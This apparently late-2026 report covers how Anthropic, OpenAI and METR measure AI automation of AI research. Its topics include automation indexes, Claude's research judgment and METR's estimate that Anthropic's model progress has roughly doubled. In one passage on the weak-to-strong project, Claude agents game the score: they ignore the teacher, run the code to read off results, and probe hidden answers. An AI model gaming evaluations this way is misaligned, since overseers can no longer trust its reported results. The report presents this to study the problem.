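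Epoch AI acknowledges that the ratings on its list don't show which tasks AI would have to take over before progress sped up sharply. Some tasks may also disappear. For example, people write memos to tell each other what an experiment found, but AI models may have other ways to share that information. Epoch AI also acknowledges that future systems could make progress in ways that look nothing like human research, which a list based on human jobs would miss.

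### How Anthropic built its index

Anthropic released its R&D Automation Index on 17 September 2026. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the release came a few days after Amodei called on the leading AI companies to coordinate a slowdown. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index as one of three measurements to help the public follow AI development. The other two concern how AI agents are overseen and how compute is divided.

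The company built the index in five steps:

1. In July 2026 it sampled its staff and collected about 15,000 tasks from their work.
2. It grouped those tasks into 542 "nodes", each standing for one kind of work.
3. Claude rated the work on a scale of automation levels from AL0 to AL5.
4. Anthropic checked Claude's ratings against employees' own.
5. It applied the July set of tasks to other months, going back to February, so that every month's figure describes the same work.

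The upper levels have the same names as Epoch AI's: "collaborates" for AL3, "leads" for AL4 and full autonomy for AL5. To see how they differ, suppose a data pipeline, a chain of programs that prepares material for training, stops in the middle of the night.

At AL3, an engineer reads the error message in the morning, suspects a damaged file and asks Claude to look for it. Claude finds the file and writes code to deal with it, but the engineer decides whether to repair the file or leave it out, and she restarts the pipeline herself.

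At AL4, an engineer tells Claude that the pipeline has failed and asks Claude to get it working. Claude finds the fault, chooses a fix, tests it and prepares the restart. The engineer checks the work, perhaps objects to something, and approves the result.

At AL5, Claude notices the failure at night, repairs it and restarts the pipeline before anyone arrives. The engineer may never hear about it.

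Claude could write exactly the same ten lines of code in all three cases, so its share of the code couldn't tell them apart.

### From under 1 per cent to 26 per cent

Park's (2026) Korean summary of Anthropic's page, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, gives the August results as 26 per cent at AL4, more than 90 per cent at AL3 or above, and none at AL5. The other rows in this table follow by subtraction.

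| Level | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D, August 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| AL5, autonomous | 0% |
| AL4, Claude leads | 26% |
| AL3, Claude collaborates | More than 64% |
| AL0 to AL2 | Less than 10% |

In February, the month of Krieger's talk, Claude led less than 1 per cent of the AI R&D that Anthropic later measured, and people led the rest. This is the most direct test available of what people read into his remark. The figure also fits Anthropic's conclusion that month that Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace a junior researcher.

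By August, Claude was leading about a quarter of the work and doing large pieces of nearly all the rest. By this measure, AI was not yet doing Anthropic's research in February, but by August it was doing more than typing the code. None of the work was fully autonomous, which Anthropic requires for recursive self-improvement in the narrow sense.

A steady improvement in Claude's abilities could have produced this startling rise, because the headline figure counts only work that has reached AL4, and many tasks can pass that threshold at once. Suppose each task had a finer score behind its rating, anything above 3.5 counted as AL4, and the scores formed a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a level. An average of 2.28 would then put 0.7 per cent of tasks at AL4. An average of 3.18 would put 26 per cent there and about 91 per cent at AL3 or above, much like the August results. An improvement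 of less than one level in the average task could therefore account for the whole change.

On the same curve, another improvement of that size would take the index from 26 per cent to about 88. That may not happen, because the remaining tasks may be harder and may not improve along with the rest. But even if Claude improves at a constant rate, the index should rise slowly, then very fast, then slowly again.

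The index also can't be converted into a labour acceleration. If Claude had eliminated 26 per cent of the staff's hours, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of about 1.35 times. The true figure could be lower, because people still supervise AL4 work and those tasks may account for less than 26 per cent of the hours. It could also be much higher, because Claude does large parts of the AL3 work too, a category at least two and a half times as big.

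### Claude as the judge of Claude

Claude is the main rater of its own contribution. It may overrate itself, but ordinary mistakes would also push the figure up. Much more work is at AL3 than at AL4, so if Claude misjudged both equally often, it would move more tasks up than down. If it put 10 per cent of the true AL3 work in AL4 and 10 per cent of the true AL4 work in AL3, and the two levels together made up 92 per cent of the total, a measured 26 per cent at AL4 would correspond to a true figure of 21 per cent.

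The February result limits how often the rater could have mistaken "collaborates" for "leads". Claude was already writing most of Anthropic's code then, so much of the work was probably at AL3. If the rater had often made that mistake, it would have reported several per cent of the work at AL4 in February, but it reported less than 1 per cent. Random error is therefore a poor explanation for the rise. A bias that affects the two months differently could still explain part of it. For example, a rater might credit a newer model with leading because it expects newer models to lead.

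Anthropic's comparison with employees is a sensible check, but agreement at the boundary between AL3 and AL4 matters most. Two raters who never differ by more than one level could still produce very different headline figures if all their disagreements were between AL3 and AL4. Employees are also an imperfect standard. An engineer who approves Claude's plan after a glance may feel that she led the task, while a colleague who spent an hour correcting a similar plan may feel that Claude did.

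According to Park, outside verification would require a method that companies share and a check on the judging model by a third party or another company's model. The check should be fairly easy. If a model from Google or OpenAI rated the same tasks from the same evidence and also arrived at about a quarter, there would be much less reason to suspect that the judging model favoured Claude, although the two models might still share some biases.

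Anthropic also says it will give outside evaluators from several organisations about as much access as its internal risk assessors have. METR has since examined the company closely, but in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The public can therefore read METR's conclusions but can't follow all of its reasoning.

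It is unclear whether Anthropic benefits more from a high figure or a low one. A high figure supports Amodei's case that AI development needs slowing down and may also impress investors, while a low figure would make Anthropic's models look safer. The company has at least published a definition that others can dispute, which it did not do for the percentages of its code that Claude writes.

### The July basket

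Because Anthropic used a fixed list of tasks, the rise from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent can't come from staff having moved on to tasks that are easier for Claude. Economists measuring inflation likewise price the same basket of goods in different months, so that they don't mistake a change in what people buy for a change in prices.

Fixing the basket in July, however, could make the rise look bigger than it would with February's tasks. The list describes what Anthropic's staff were doing after months of working with capable agents, and some of those tasks may hardly have existed in February. If people had started building more dashboards because Claude made them easier to build, the July basket would include more dashboards than a February one, and Claude would naturally lead more of that work in August.

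Sampling staff could also understate Claude's role, because it finds tasks that staff are still involved in. If Claude had taken over a chore so completely by July that nobody thought about it any more, the chore could be missing from the basket, and Claude's work on it would not be counted. This may also partly explain why AL5 was zero. At least one small job at Anthropic probably ran without a person by August, but a list drawn from people's work could easily miss it.

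Before the index came out, a commenter on Redwood Research's blog called the "fraction of work done by AIs" relatively useless as a measure, because having AIs changes what work a company does. That is too harsh if the question is who is in charge of a given set of tasks, but it is a fair objection to using the index to measure progress. Anthropic's staff will move on to new work, and the July basket will cover less and less of what they do. Claude could end up leading nearly all of the July tasks while people worked on problems outside the basket.

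The index also measures what Claude does at Anthropic, which depends on the company's rules as well as on Claude's ability. A firm that required a person to approve each step would score lower on it with the same model. Anthropic expects its numbers to shift if the leading companies agree on a slower pace.

### A share of tasks is not a share of importance

If Claude repairs a data pipeline and a person decides which of ten experiments gets the computing power, Claude leads half of the tasks, but the person has far more influence over the next model.

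In its June essay, Anthropic put the setting of direction at a single-digit percentage of the work. If that is right, Claude could lead more than 90 per cent of AI R&D, by share of work, without choosing a single research direction. People who think that choosing the direction is the research would say that the index could reach 90 per cent without measuring what matters.

Publishing the ratings separately for each category of work would be more useful than weighting tasks by importance or hours. Readers could then see whether the 26 per cent consisted mostly of building and running things or included some of the decisions. Nobody knows how to weight tasks by importance. A bug fix can look less important than a decision about which recipe to scale up, but that decision may rest on a comparison the bug has spoiled. Weighting by hours would be easier, but it would give even less credit to decisions,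 which are often quick.

Compute figures that Anthropic published alongside the index give some indication of how AI-led work was split between safety and other research. Park reports that in one week of July, safety research used 6 per cent of the compute spent on AI R&D but 12 per cent of the compute spent on AI-led AI R&D. Safety was such a small part of the total that excluding it barely changes the share of compute that went to AI-led work. Outside safety, that share was about 0.94 times the overall share. The figures cover only one week and measure compute rather than tasks, but the AI-led work evidently wasn't confined to safety projects.

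### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI published its own account, *Research acceleration* (2026), on 6 September, eleven days before Anthropic's. The company announced that it had met its goal of having an "automated research intern" by that month. It defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

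The words "well-defined" and "under human direction" make this easier than a junior researcher's job, which involves coping with vague instructions and conflicting priorities. On Anthropic's scale, OpenAI's intern could be at AL3 or AL4, depending on how closely people direct it. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up.

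By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 hours of agent time for every hour of human labour. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked. At the prices customers pay, the median researcher by agent use was using more than $600 of agent time a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000.

An agent-workday measures running time. In eight hours, an agent might finish something that would take a person a week, or pursue an idea that fails. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly warns that the figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The figure also doesn't show who is leading, because one person closely directing three agents would give the same ratio as one person leaving three agents to work on their own.

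OpenAI also sorted the text that its coding agents produced into Epoch AI's categories. In January most of it was research and infrastructure code. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and the monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the text.

That last result is weaker evidence that people do the deciding than it seems, because plans are short. "Run the second and fifth experiments, and drop the rest" is a single sentence, but carrying it out may take thousands of lines of code. Planning would be a tiny fraction of an agent's output even if the agent chose every experiment in the company. OpenAI's explicit statement that people set the priorities is better evidence than its count of the text.

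OpenAI's figures on interventions come closer to measuring who leads. The company used an automated classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks researchers gave them, and excluded uncertain cases. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Such tasks could still count as AL4, since that level includes supervision and correction. But a typical success on a task of that length was a joint effort, and four to eight hours is well short of the few days in OpenAI's definition of an intern.

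OpenAI's researchers were posting less often in one of the main internal channels where they ask other teams for technical help, and as far as the company knows, the questions hadn't moved to another channel run by people. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. Researchers seem to have been taking these problems to agents and getting answers that were good enough. This evidence doesn't depend on a model's judgement or on anyone's estimate of their own productivity. It supports the claim that AI had taken over a lot of troubleshooting, which is engineering. It doesn't show whether the way researchers choose research directions had changed as well, because they don't bring that choice to a help channel.

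In both companies' accounts, agents do most of the execution and people still make the main decisions, so the accounts are more alike than their headlines suggest. The figures can't be used to rank the companies, because Anthropic counts tasks by who leads them and OpenAI counts hours of running time.

### More direct measures of who decides

Six months earlier, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, had proposed fourteen metrics for tracking the automation of AI R&D and its effects. They argued that no single number would be enough and that different metrics could make up for each other's weaknesses. These are the ones that bear most on who does the research:

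| Metric | What a company would record | Sign of more automation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-stakes decisions | How AI took part in setting research priorities and in decisions on training and release | AI has a significant part in them |
| Permission lists | What AI may do, and how much human approval it needs | AI may take significant actions alone |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent on each activity, from tracking software | People move out of some activities |
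| Headcount | Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Fewer researchers |
| Capital share | Compute spending as a share of all AI R&D spending | A rising share |
| Team comparisons | Results of people alone, AI alone and mixed teams on the same tasks | AI alone does best |

The spending and staffing figures would be fairly easy to collect, and a company couldn't improve them with generous ratings. But they are indirect measures. A company's capital share would rise if it bought many more chips without changing how it worked. Headcount could grow even as AI took over most of the work, if the company was expanding fast enough.

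At AL4 a person supervises and approves the work, but the rating doesn't show whether the supervision improves it. The team comparison would test this. If AI working alone did as well as AI with a supervisor, the supervisor's approval would be a formality, and the work would be closer to AL5 than its rating implied. If the mixed team did much better, people would still be making an important contribution even where Claude led. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that such experiments are expensive, that the result depends on how skilled the people are, and that well-defined tasks favour AI working alone while ambiguous ones favour collaboration.

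Companies have begun to publish some of this. Anthropic's compute figures are a version of one proposed metric. OpenAI's November follow-up to its September account included sections on where researchers spend their time and on agent use relative to the cost of human labour.

The survey of high-stakes decisions would be the best complement to Anthropic's index. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest running it each time a company makes such a decision, for example when it settles its research agenda or commits to a training run. The answers would still be self-reports, but there are few enough of these decisions that someone could record, for each one, who proposed the options, who compared them, and whether the people in charge chose something other than what the model recommended. If they almost never did, Claude would be leading the research in a sense that a count of 15,000 tasks might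 well not show. Chan, Padarath and colleagues recognise that companies may not want to reveal this information, and suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals.

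## Whether Claude can choose experiments and judge results

A record of who made a company's decisions would show how far the company trusts Claude to make them, but not how well Claude would choose if people let it decide more. Anthropic and METR have tested Claude's judgment more directly, on research problems ranging from tightly specified to almost completely open. In 2026, Claude beat skilled people when someone else had set the goal and the scoring. It did much worse when it had to decide what was worth doing, and there is hardly any evidence that it can choose research problems well.

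### Speeding up training code

Anthropic runs the same test on every model it releases. Claude gets a program that trains a small AI model, and has to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again.

| Who | When | Speed compared with the starting program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | About 3 times |
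| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 34 times |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | About 52 times |
| Skilled human researcher | In four to eight hours | About 4 times |

The speed-up multiple depends heavily on how slow the program was at the start. Suppose the original program takes 520 minutes and Claude's version takes 10, a 52-fold speed-up. If a skilled researcher had first cut the time to 130 minutes, Claude's version would count as a 13-fold speed-up, and if specialists had spent months cutting it to 12 minutes, a 1.2-fold speed-up. The code that trains Anthropic's large models is presumably much closer to the last case, because the company has strong reasons to remove waste from a program that occupies thousands of chips. Anthropic warns against reading the result as a real-world training speed-up.

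The comparisons are more informative than the multiple itself. Every Claude model started from the same program, so the rise from 3 to 52 in eleven months is a real improvement at this kind of work. The comparison with people is a little less fair, because someone with a month would get well past 4. Still, Anthropic's description of Claude's ability here as "superhuman" seems right for a timed day's work.

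METR uses a similar exercise, based on a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In November, METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a "substantial step above" Fable 5.1, an earlier Claude model, on verifiable tasks, where a program can check the answer. Mythos 5.2's strong result on this exercise was one of the main reasons for that assessment.

Models have also become good at reproducing other people's research. In a test called CORE-Bench, a model is given the code and data behind a published paper and has to get the same results. AI systems managed this about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and nearly every time fifteen months later.

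The speed test involves small experimental decisions. Claude has to guess which part of the program is slowing it down, and notice when a change meant to help has made it slower. But timing the program soon shows whether a guess was bad, and nobody asks Claude whether the program was worth speeding up.

### Nine agents and an open problem

A project that Anthropic published in April 2026 left much more to Claude. It addressed the AI safety problem of how people can train a model more capable than themselves when they can't reliably tell which of its answers are right. Researchers study this problem by using a weak model in place of the people. They train the weak model to be a mediocre teacher and have it label a set of examples, some of them incorrectly. They then use these labels to train a stronger model, without showing it the true labels. Ideally, the stronger model ends up better than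 its teacher.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is what the stronger model, the student, achieves when it trains on correct labels. In an invented example where the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time and the student could reach 80 per cent, a PGR of 0.23 means the student is right 64.6 per cent of the time, and a PGR of 0.97 means it is right 79.4 per cent of the time.

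Two of the researchers spent seven days on the problem and scored 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.97 within five days. Their combined running time was 800 hours, and the work cost about $18,000. In the main task, the models had to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Each copy of Claude thought of its own ideas, designed and ran the experiments, and posted its findings on a forum for the others. A server scored every attempt.

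One of the agents' methods, for example, checked each of the teacher's labels against the stronger model's internal representations of the examples. It treated a label as suspect if similar examples had different labels. The method then discarded the less trustworthy half of the data and trained on the rest, reaching a PGR of 0.75. Wen and colleagues describe this idea as "alien", and say the agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail, so human taste was a poor guide here too.

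The comparison of 0.97 with 0.23 makes the agents look better than they were. The two researchers had spent their week tuning four existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents' 800 hours also equal about five months of full-time work for one person, who would probably have got well past 0.23 in that time, though at a cost of much more than $18,000. The agents could also submit as many attempts as they liked, so they could fit their methods to the test itself.

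Wen and colleagues checked for this by applying two of the agents' methods to new kinds of data. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the project, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on computer code, the latter about double the score of the researchers' tuned methods. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse than its teacher on code. Some of the ideas were therefore real discoveries, but the researchers needed further tests to identify them.

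The last test was on Claude Sonnet 4, using the infrastructure Anthropic uses to train its own products. Earlier experiments had used much smaller models so that each training run took less than two hours. On Sonnet 4, the agents' method gained half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the paper identifies it as one that had scored 0.78 on the chat task, so the best method may never have been tested at this scale. Wen and colleagues suspect the problem was how they had adapted the method. They also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit quirks of the data and models used to develop them. Predicting which small-scale results will hold at full size is a large part of a research lead's job, and this project provides no evidence that the agents could do it.

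### What people contributed

People chose the problem, which Anthropic calls "unusually well-suited to automation" because it has a single objective score. They also gave each agent a different starting point, such as using tools that look inside the model, or giving some training examples more weight than others. These hints were deliberately vague and can't have taken long to write. Yet without them the agents quickly settled on a few similar ideas, and their best PGR was somewhat less than 0.7, a little under three times the human figure. The hints apparently raised the share of the gap that the agents closed by more than 25 percentage points.

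This weakness matters for any plan to replace researchers with thousands of copies of one model. Nine copies of Claude start with the same training and the same hunches, unlike nine human researchers, so adding more copies may mostly repeat the same experiments.

During development, Wen and colleagues also had Claude write a large pool of specific research ideas in advance for the agents to carry out. This worked much worse than giving the agents vague directions and letting them develop ideas as they went. Claude's ideas leaned towards a few favourite approaches, and many that sounded principled didn't work. These trials were preliminary, but they are some of the most direct evidence about Claude's research taste in early 2026. Claude could not tell good ideas from bad ones by thinking about them, though it could respond sensibly to results. When nobody prescribed a workflow, it ran small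 tests of an idea before committing to a full training run, as good researchers do.

Anthropic concludes that "the sheer volume of ideas might compensate for a lack of 'taste'". Wen and colleagues go further and wonder whether research needs taste at all, or only enough variety. They have a point for this project, because when a test takes two hours on a small model and a server returns the score, there is little reason to spend a day debating which idea to test. The argument gets weaker as tests get more expensive. A company that can run only three near-full-size experiments a month can't test all 300 of its ideas, so it needs someone who can discard most of them first.

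The argument also depends on the score being trustworthy, but the agents kept finding ways to raise it without solving the problem. On the mathematics data, one agent found that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the student pick that answer. On the coding data, where the task was to predict whether a program worked, an agent ran the programs and read off the results. Agents also worked out some of the hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up.

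The researchers had not predicted these tricks, but they detected them and disqualified the results. When they patched the set-up, the agents found new tricks. A researcher who wanted to know how to supervise a stronger model would see at once that such a result was worthless. Perhaps the agents could have seen this too, and pursued the score because that was their job. Either way, a person had to decide which results counted.

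### Original ideas in mathematics

Some of the best evidence that Claude can have original ideas comes from pure mathematics. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the mathematics site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that on 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper by Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem.

An operator is a rule that moves the points of a space in a consistent way, as a rotation does. When a globe spins, every point on its axis stays on the axis, so the axis is an "invariant subspace" of that rotation. For decades, mathematicians had wanted to know whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space has a closed subspace, other than the zero vector and the whole space, that it maps into itself. Claude proved that the answer is no by constructing an operator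 with no such subspace. An internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

The AI researchers whom Epoch AI interviewed in 2024 named long chains of reasoning and unfamiliar problems as obstacles to automating research. A solution to a problem that had stumped specialists for decades is strong evidence that neither obstacle is permanent. Claude presumably also chose well which constructions to pursue and which to drop, and in that sense it showed taste.

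But mathematicians had already stated the problem precisely and agreed that it mattered, and anyone with a proof checker can tell whether a solution is right. A researcher at an AI company deciding what to try next may have forty questions to choose from, nobody knows which of them matter, and the answer to any one may be a two-point gain that could be luck. A failed proof also uses far fewer resources than a failed training run, so a model can abandon many attempts at a theorem before one succeeds. The result shows that Claude can be highly original on a problem somebody has set, but mathematics of this kind doesn't test whether it can choose the problem.

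### Picking the next step

Most decisions in research are much smaller than the choice of a problem. When a training run keeps crashing or a model scores badly on a test, for example, a researcher has to decide what to look at next. Anthropic tested Claude on decisions like these, using Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended investigations.

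The test worked like this:

1. Anthropic found 129 moments at which the researcher had taken a detour, following a direction that led the session astray before it got back on track.
2. It showed a Claude model the session up to that moment, and nothing after it.
3. The model said what it would do next.
4. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step.

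Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51 per cent of the time. Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026.

Anthropic had picked the first set of moments because the researcher went wrong in them, so it repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong. The judge preferred the models' suggestions to these moves only about 20 per cent of the time.

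Neither percentage measures how often Claude makes better decisions than a researcher. Almost any sensible alternative has a good chance of beating a choice that turned out badly, so it is a little surprising that Opus 4.5 did so only half the time. Even an excellent researcher would have trouble improving on a choice that turned out well. Claude might also have suggested the same good step as the researcher, which would not count as better, so the 20 per cent figure doesn't mean that Claude was wrong in the other 80 per cent of cases.

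The two sets together give a rough idea of what would happen if Claude made all the decisions. Suppose a quarter of a researcher's choices are poor and the rest are strong, and Claude improves on 64 per cent of the poor ones and 20 per cent of the strong ones. It would then improve on 31 per cent of all the choices. It would improve on more than half only if more than two-thirds of the researcher's choices were poor. Real sessions also contain many middling choices, which neither set covers.

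So in spring 2026 Claude was often worth asking for a second opinion when an investigation was going badly, but would have been a poor replacement for a researcher who was doing well. A researcher mid-session doesn't know which situation they are in. Anthropic could sort the moments into two sets only because it knew how the sessions had ended. A researcher who asks Claude at every step still has to judge whether its suggestion is better than their own plan.

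The rise from 51 to 64 per cent, or about 17 more wins out of 129, is better evidence than either figure alone because both models were tested on the same moments. If the two results were independent, a gain of anywhere from about 1 to 25 points would be consistent with the data, so the improvement is probably real but its size is very uncertain. Anthropic's description of it as an "early signal" is about right.

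The judge was also a Claude model, which could have biased it towards Claude's suggestions. The second set is some evidence against this, since a judge that simply favoured other copies of Claude would have preferred their suggestions more often against the strong human moves as well. Hindsight still affects the comparison. The judge knew that the researcher's detour had failed, but nobody had tried Claude's suggestion, so the judge couldn't know whether it would have failed too.

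### Telling good ideas from bad ones

METR has tested whether Claude can find research ideas without a score to guide it. An unofficial summary of Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, headed *METR*, describes a machine-learning task whose solution depended on five key insights. The task was unpublished, so the model could not simply remember the answers. Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five insights, and Opus 4.6 had found two. METR estimated that an experienced research engineer would need several days to a week to think of, test and implement the insights that Mythos Preview found.

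Finding four of the five insights is impressive, although a single task can't measure progress precisely. But the model judged the quality of its ideas badly, didn't test its hypotheses enough and drew overconfident conclusions. These faults make its discoveries less useful, because somebody still has to pick out the good ideas.

The next model, Claude Mythos 5, had similar trouble. In June, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and it solved some that no public model had solved before. But on a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects that last several weeks. Anthropic likewise rated Mythos 5 well below its human engineers at automated AI R&D.

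This is the same pattern as in the weak-to-strong project, except that here Claude had to choose the measure of success itself, and chose badly. In the earlier case, Claude relentlessly pursued a measure that people had supplied.

### METR's November update

On 20 November 2026, METR published a broader assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Part of it updates METR's best-known measure, the time horizon. METR has people and models attempt the same tasks and rates each task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

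METR also added tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of what AI systems can do, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

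The result on evaluations is especially relevant to AI R&D. Wen and colleagues had predicted that once agents could propose and run experiments, the bottleneck would become designing evaluations that agents can improve against without gaming them. If they are right, the models METR tested were bad at the job that automation leaves to people. It would still help to know how often METR's staff find a colleague's proposal useful, since most human ideas for evaluations probably aren't worth building either.

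Models have also improved at this task. METR rated the best models "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, and newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". A design could presumably pass that bar and still not be one METR would use. Faisal says the same update shows that no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work, which is hard to reconcile with METR's rating of Opus 5.5 unless he meant a stricter standard.

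Models' judgement lags behind their coding partly because of how companies train them. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a program can check each answer immediately. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where people may disagree about what counts as success and may not know for months whether they achieved it.

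Newsroom America reports a similar gap at OpenAI, whose models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original set. People disagree about whether the gap shows that progress on checkable tasks carries over poorly to the rest of research, or only that it carries over after a delay. The improvement in evaluation design fits a delay somewhat better, but a change between two verbal ratings is weak evidence of a trend.

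AI companies have some ways to narrow the gap. Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong supervision would let it train agents on vaguer tasks, such as working out what a research project should cover, even when the only available teacher is unreliable. The failure on Sonnet 4 suggests that this is still some way off. Wen and colleagues point to the logs that automated researchers leave behind, which include the failed ideas that people rarely publish. Training on enough of these logs might help a model predict which ideas will fail, which is a large part of taste. That could work well for experiments that need little compute, because agents can run thousands of them. The logs would contain far fewer examples of decisions about what to scale up, because those take much more compute to test.

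Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the update, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. Experts have to spend time judging each result, and they can disagree. An AI company could get better evidence than METR can, because it has a queue of real experiments waiting for chips. Anthropic could let researchers choose most of the experiments in its queue and let Claude choose the rest, without telling the people who assess the results who chose each one. After several months, it could compare how often each group's experiments had led to a change it kept.

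## Whether Anthropic's models are improving faster

If Claude is speeding up AI research a lot, Anthropic's models should be improving faster than they used to. Measuring their rate of improvement avoids some of the problems with counting code or rating tasks, because it shows what the research achieved, not who did it. METR spent eleven weeks examining the question at Anthropic in 2026. It concluded that by October the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on tasks with clear answers. METR was less sure how much of the change was due to AI.

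### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR worked on its assessment from 12 August to 29 October and published it on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and held about fifteen interviews with people at Anthropic. METR also reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. It took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of Claude, mostly to analyse the data.

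*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models and the dates on which models became available to most Anthropic employees. Those dates are useful because a model can help with research inside the company long before customers can use it. But METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves, so it had to rely on Anthropic's scores.

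METR controlled the methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk. Anthropic redacted most of the supporting evidence that METR had found most informative, and said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers go faster. METR could disclose where its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

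Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a competitor would want a detailed account of what speeds up its research. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR said the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

There are some reasons to trust that judgement. METR had already sharply criticised Anthropic's February risk report in public, and METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). However, publishing the redacted evidence too might not have settled the matter. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure what to make of it.

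### How the index works

The part of METR's case that outsiders can follow uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI built the original index to combine many benchmarks into one score. A single benchmark is informative only for a while, because early models get nearly everything wrong and later ones get nearly everything right.

The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that can compare pupils who sat different exams. In a simple version, a model's expected score on a benchmark is:

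expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

Here θ is the model's ability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise with ability. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a is 0.2. The model's expected score would then depend on its ability like this:

| Model's ability | Expected score |
| --- | --- |
| 130 | 12% |
| 140 | 50% |
| 150 | 88% |
| 160 | 98% |

The step from 140 to 150 adds 38 percentage points, but the step from 150 to 160 adds only 10. Someone who looked only at this benchmark would think progress had slowed. The index avoids this mistake by estimating every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty together, which works even if some models haven't taken every benchmark. Harder benchmarks can then distinguish models that do equally well on the easy ones.

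The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and says that the absolute slope of a trend is meaningless but that a change in slope shows progress speeding up or slowing down. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks that models can finish. A straight line on the index therefore represents exponential growth in that length, and a steeper line means that the length doubles more often.

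Anthropic's version of the index, the AECI, covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of the company's method. Few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so readers can't compare AECI scores directly with Epoch AI's.

Anthropic looks for an acceleration by plotting each model's score against its date and fitting a trend with two straight segments, one before a chosen date and one after. The acceleration is the later slope divided by the earlier one. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong that redraws METR's graph in several ways, puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the earlier rate, as METR estimates, the index used to rise by about 15 points a year.

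### How firm the estimate is

METR's main estimate is that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8.

| Analysis | Progress compared with the earlier rate |
| --- | --- |
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
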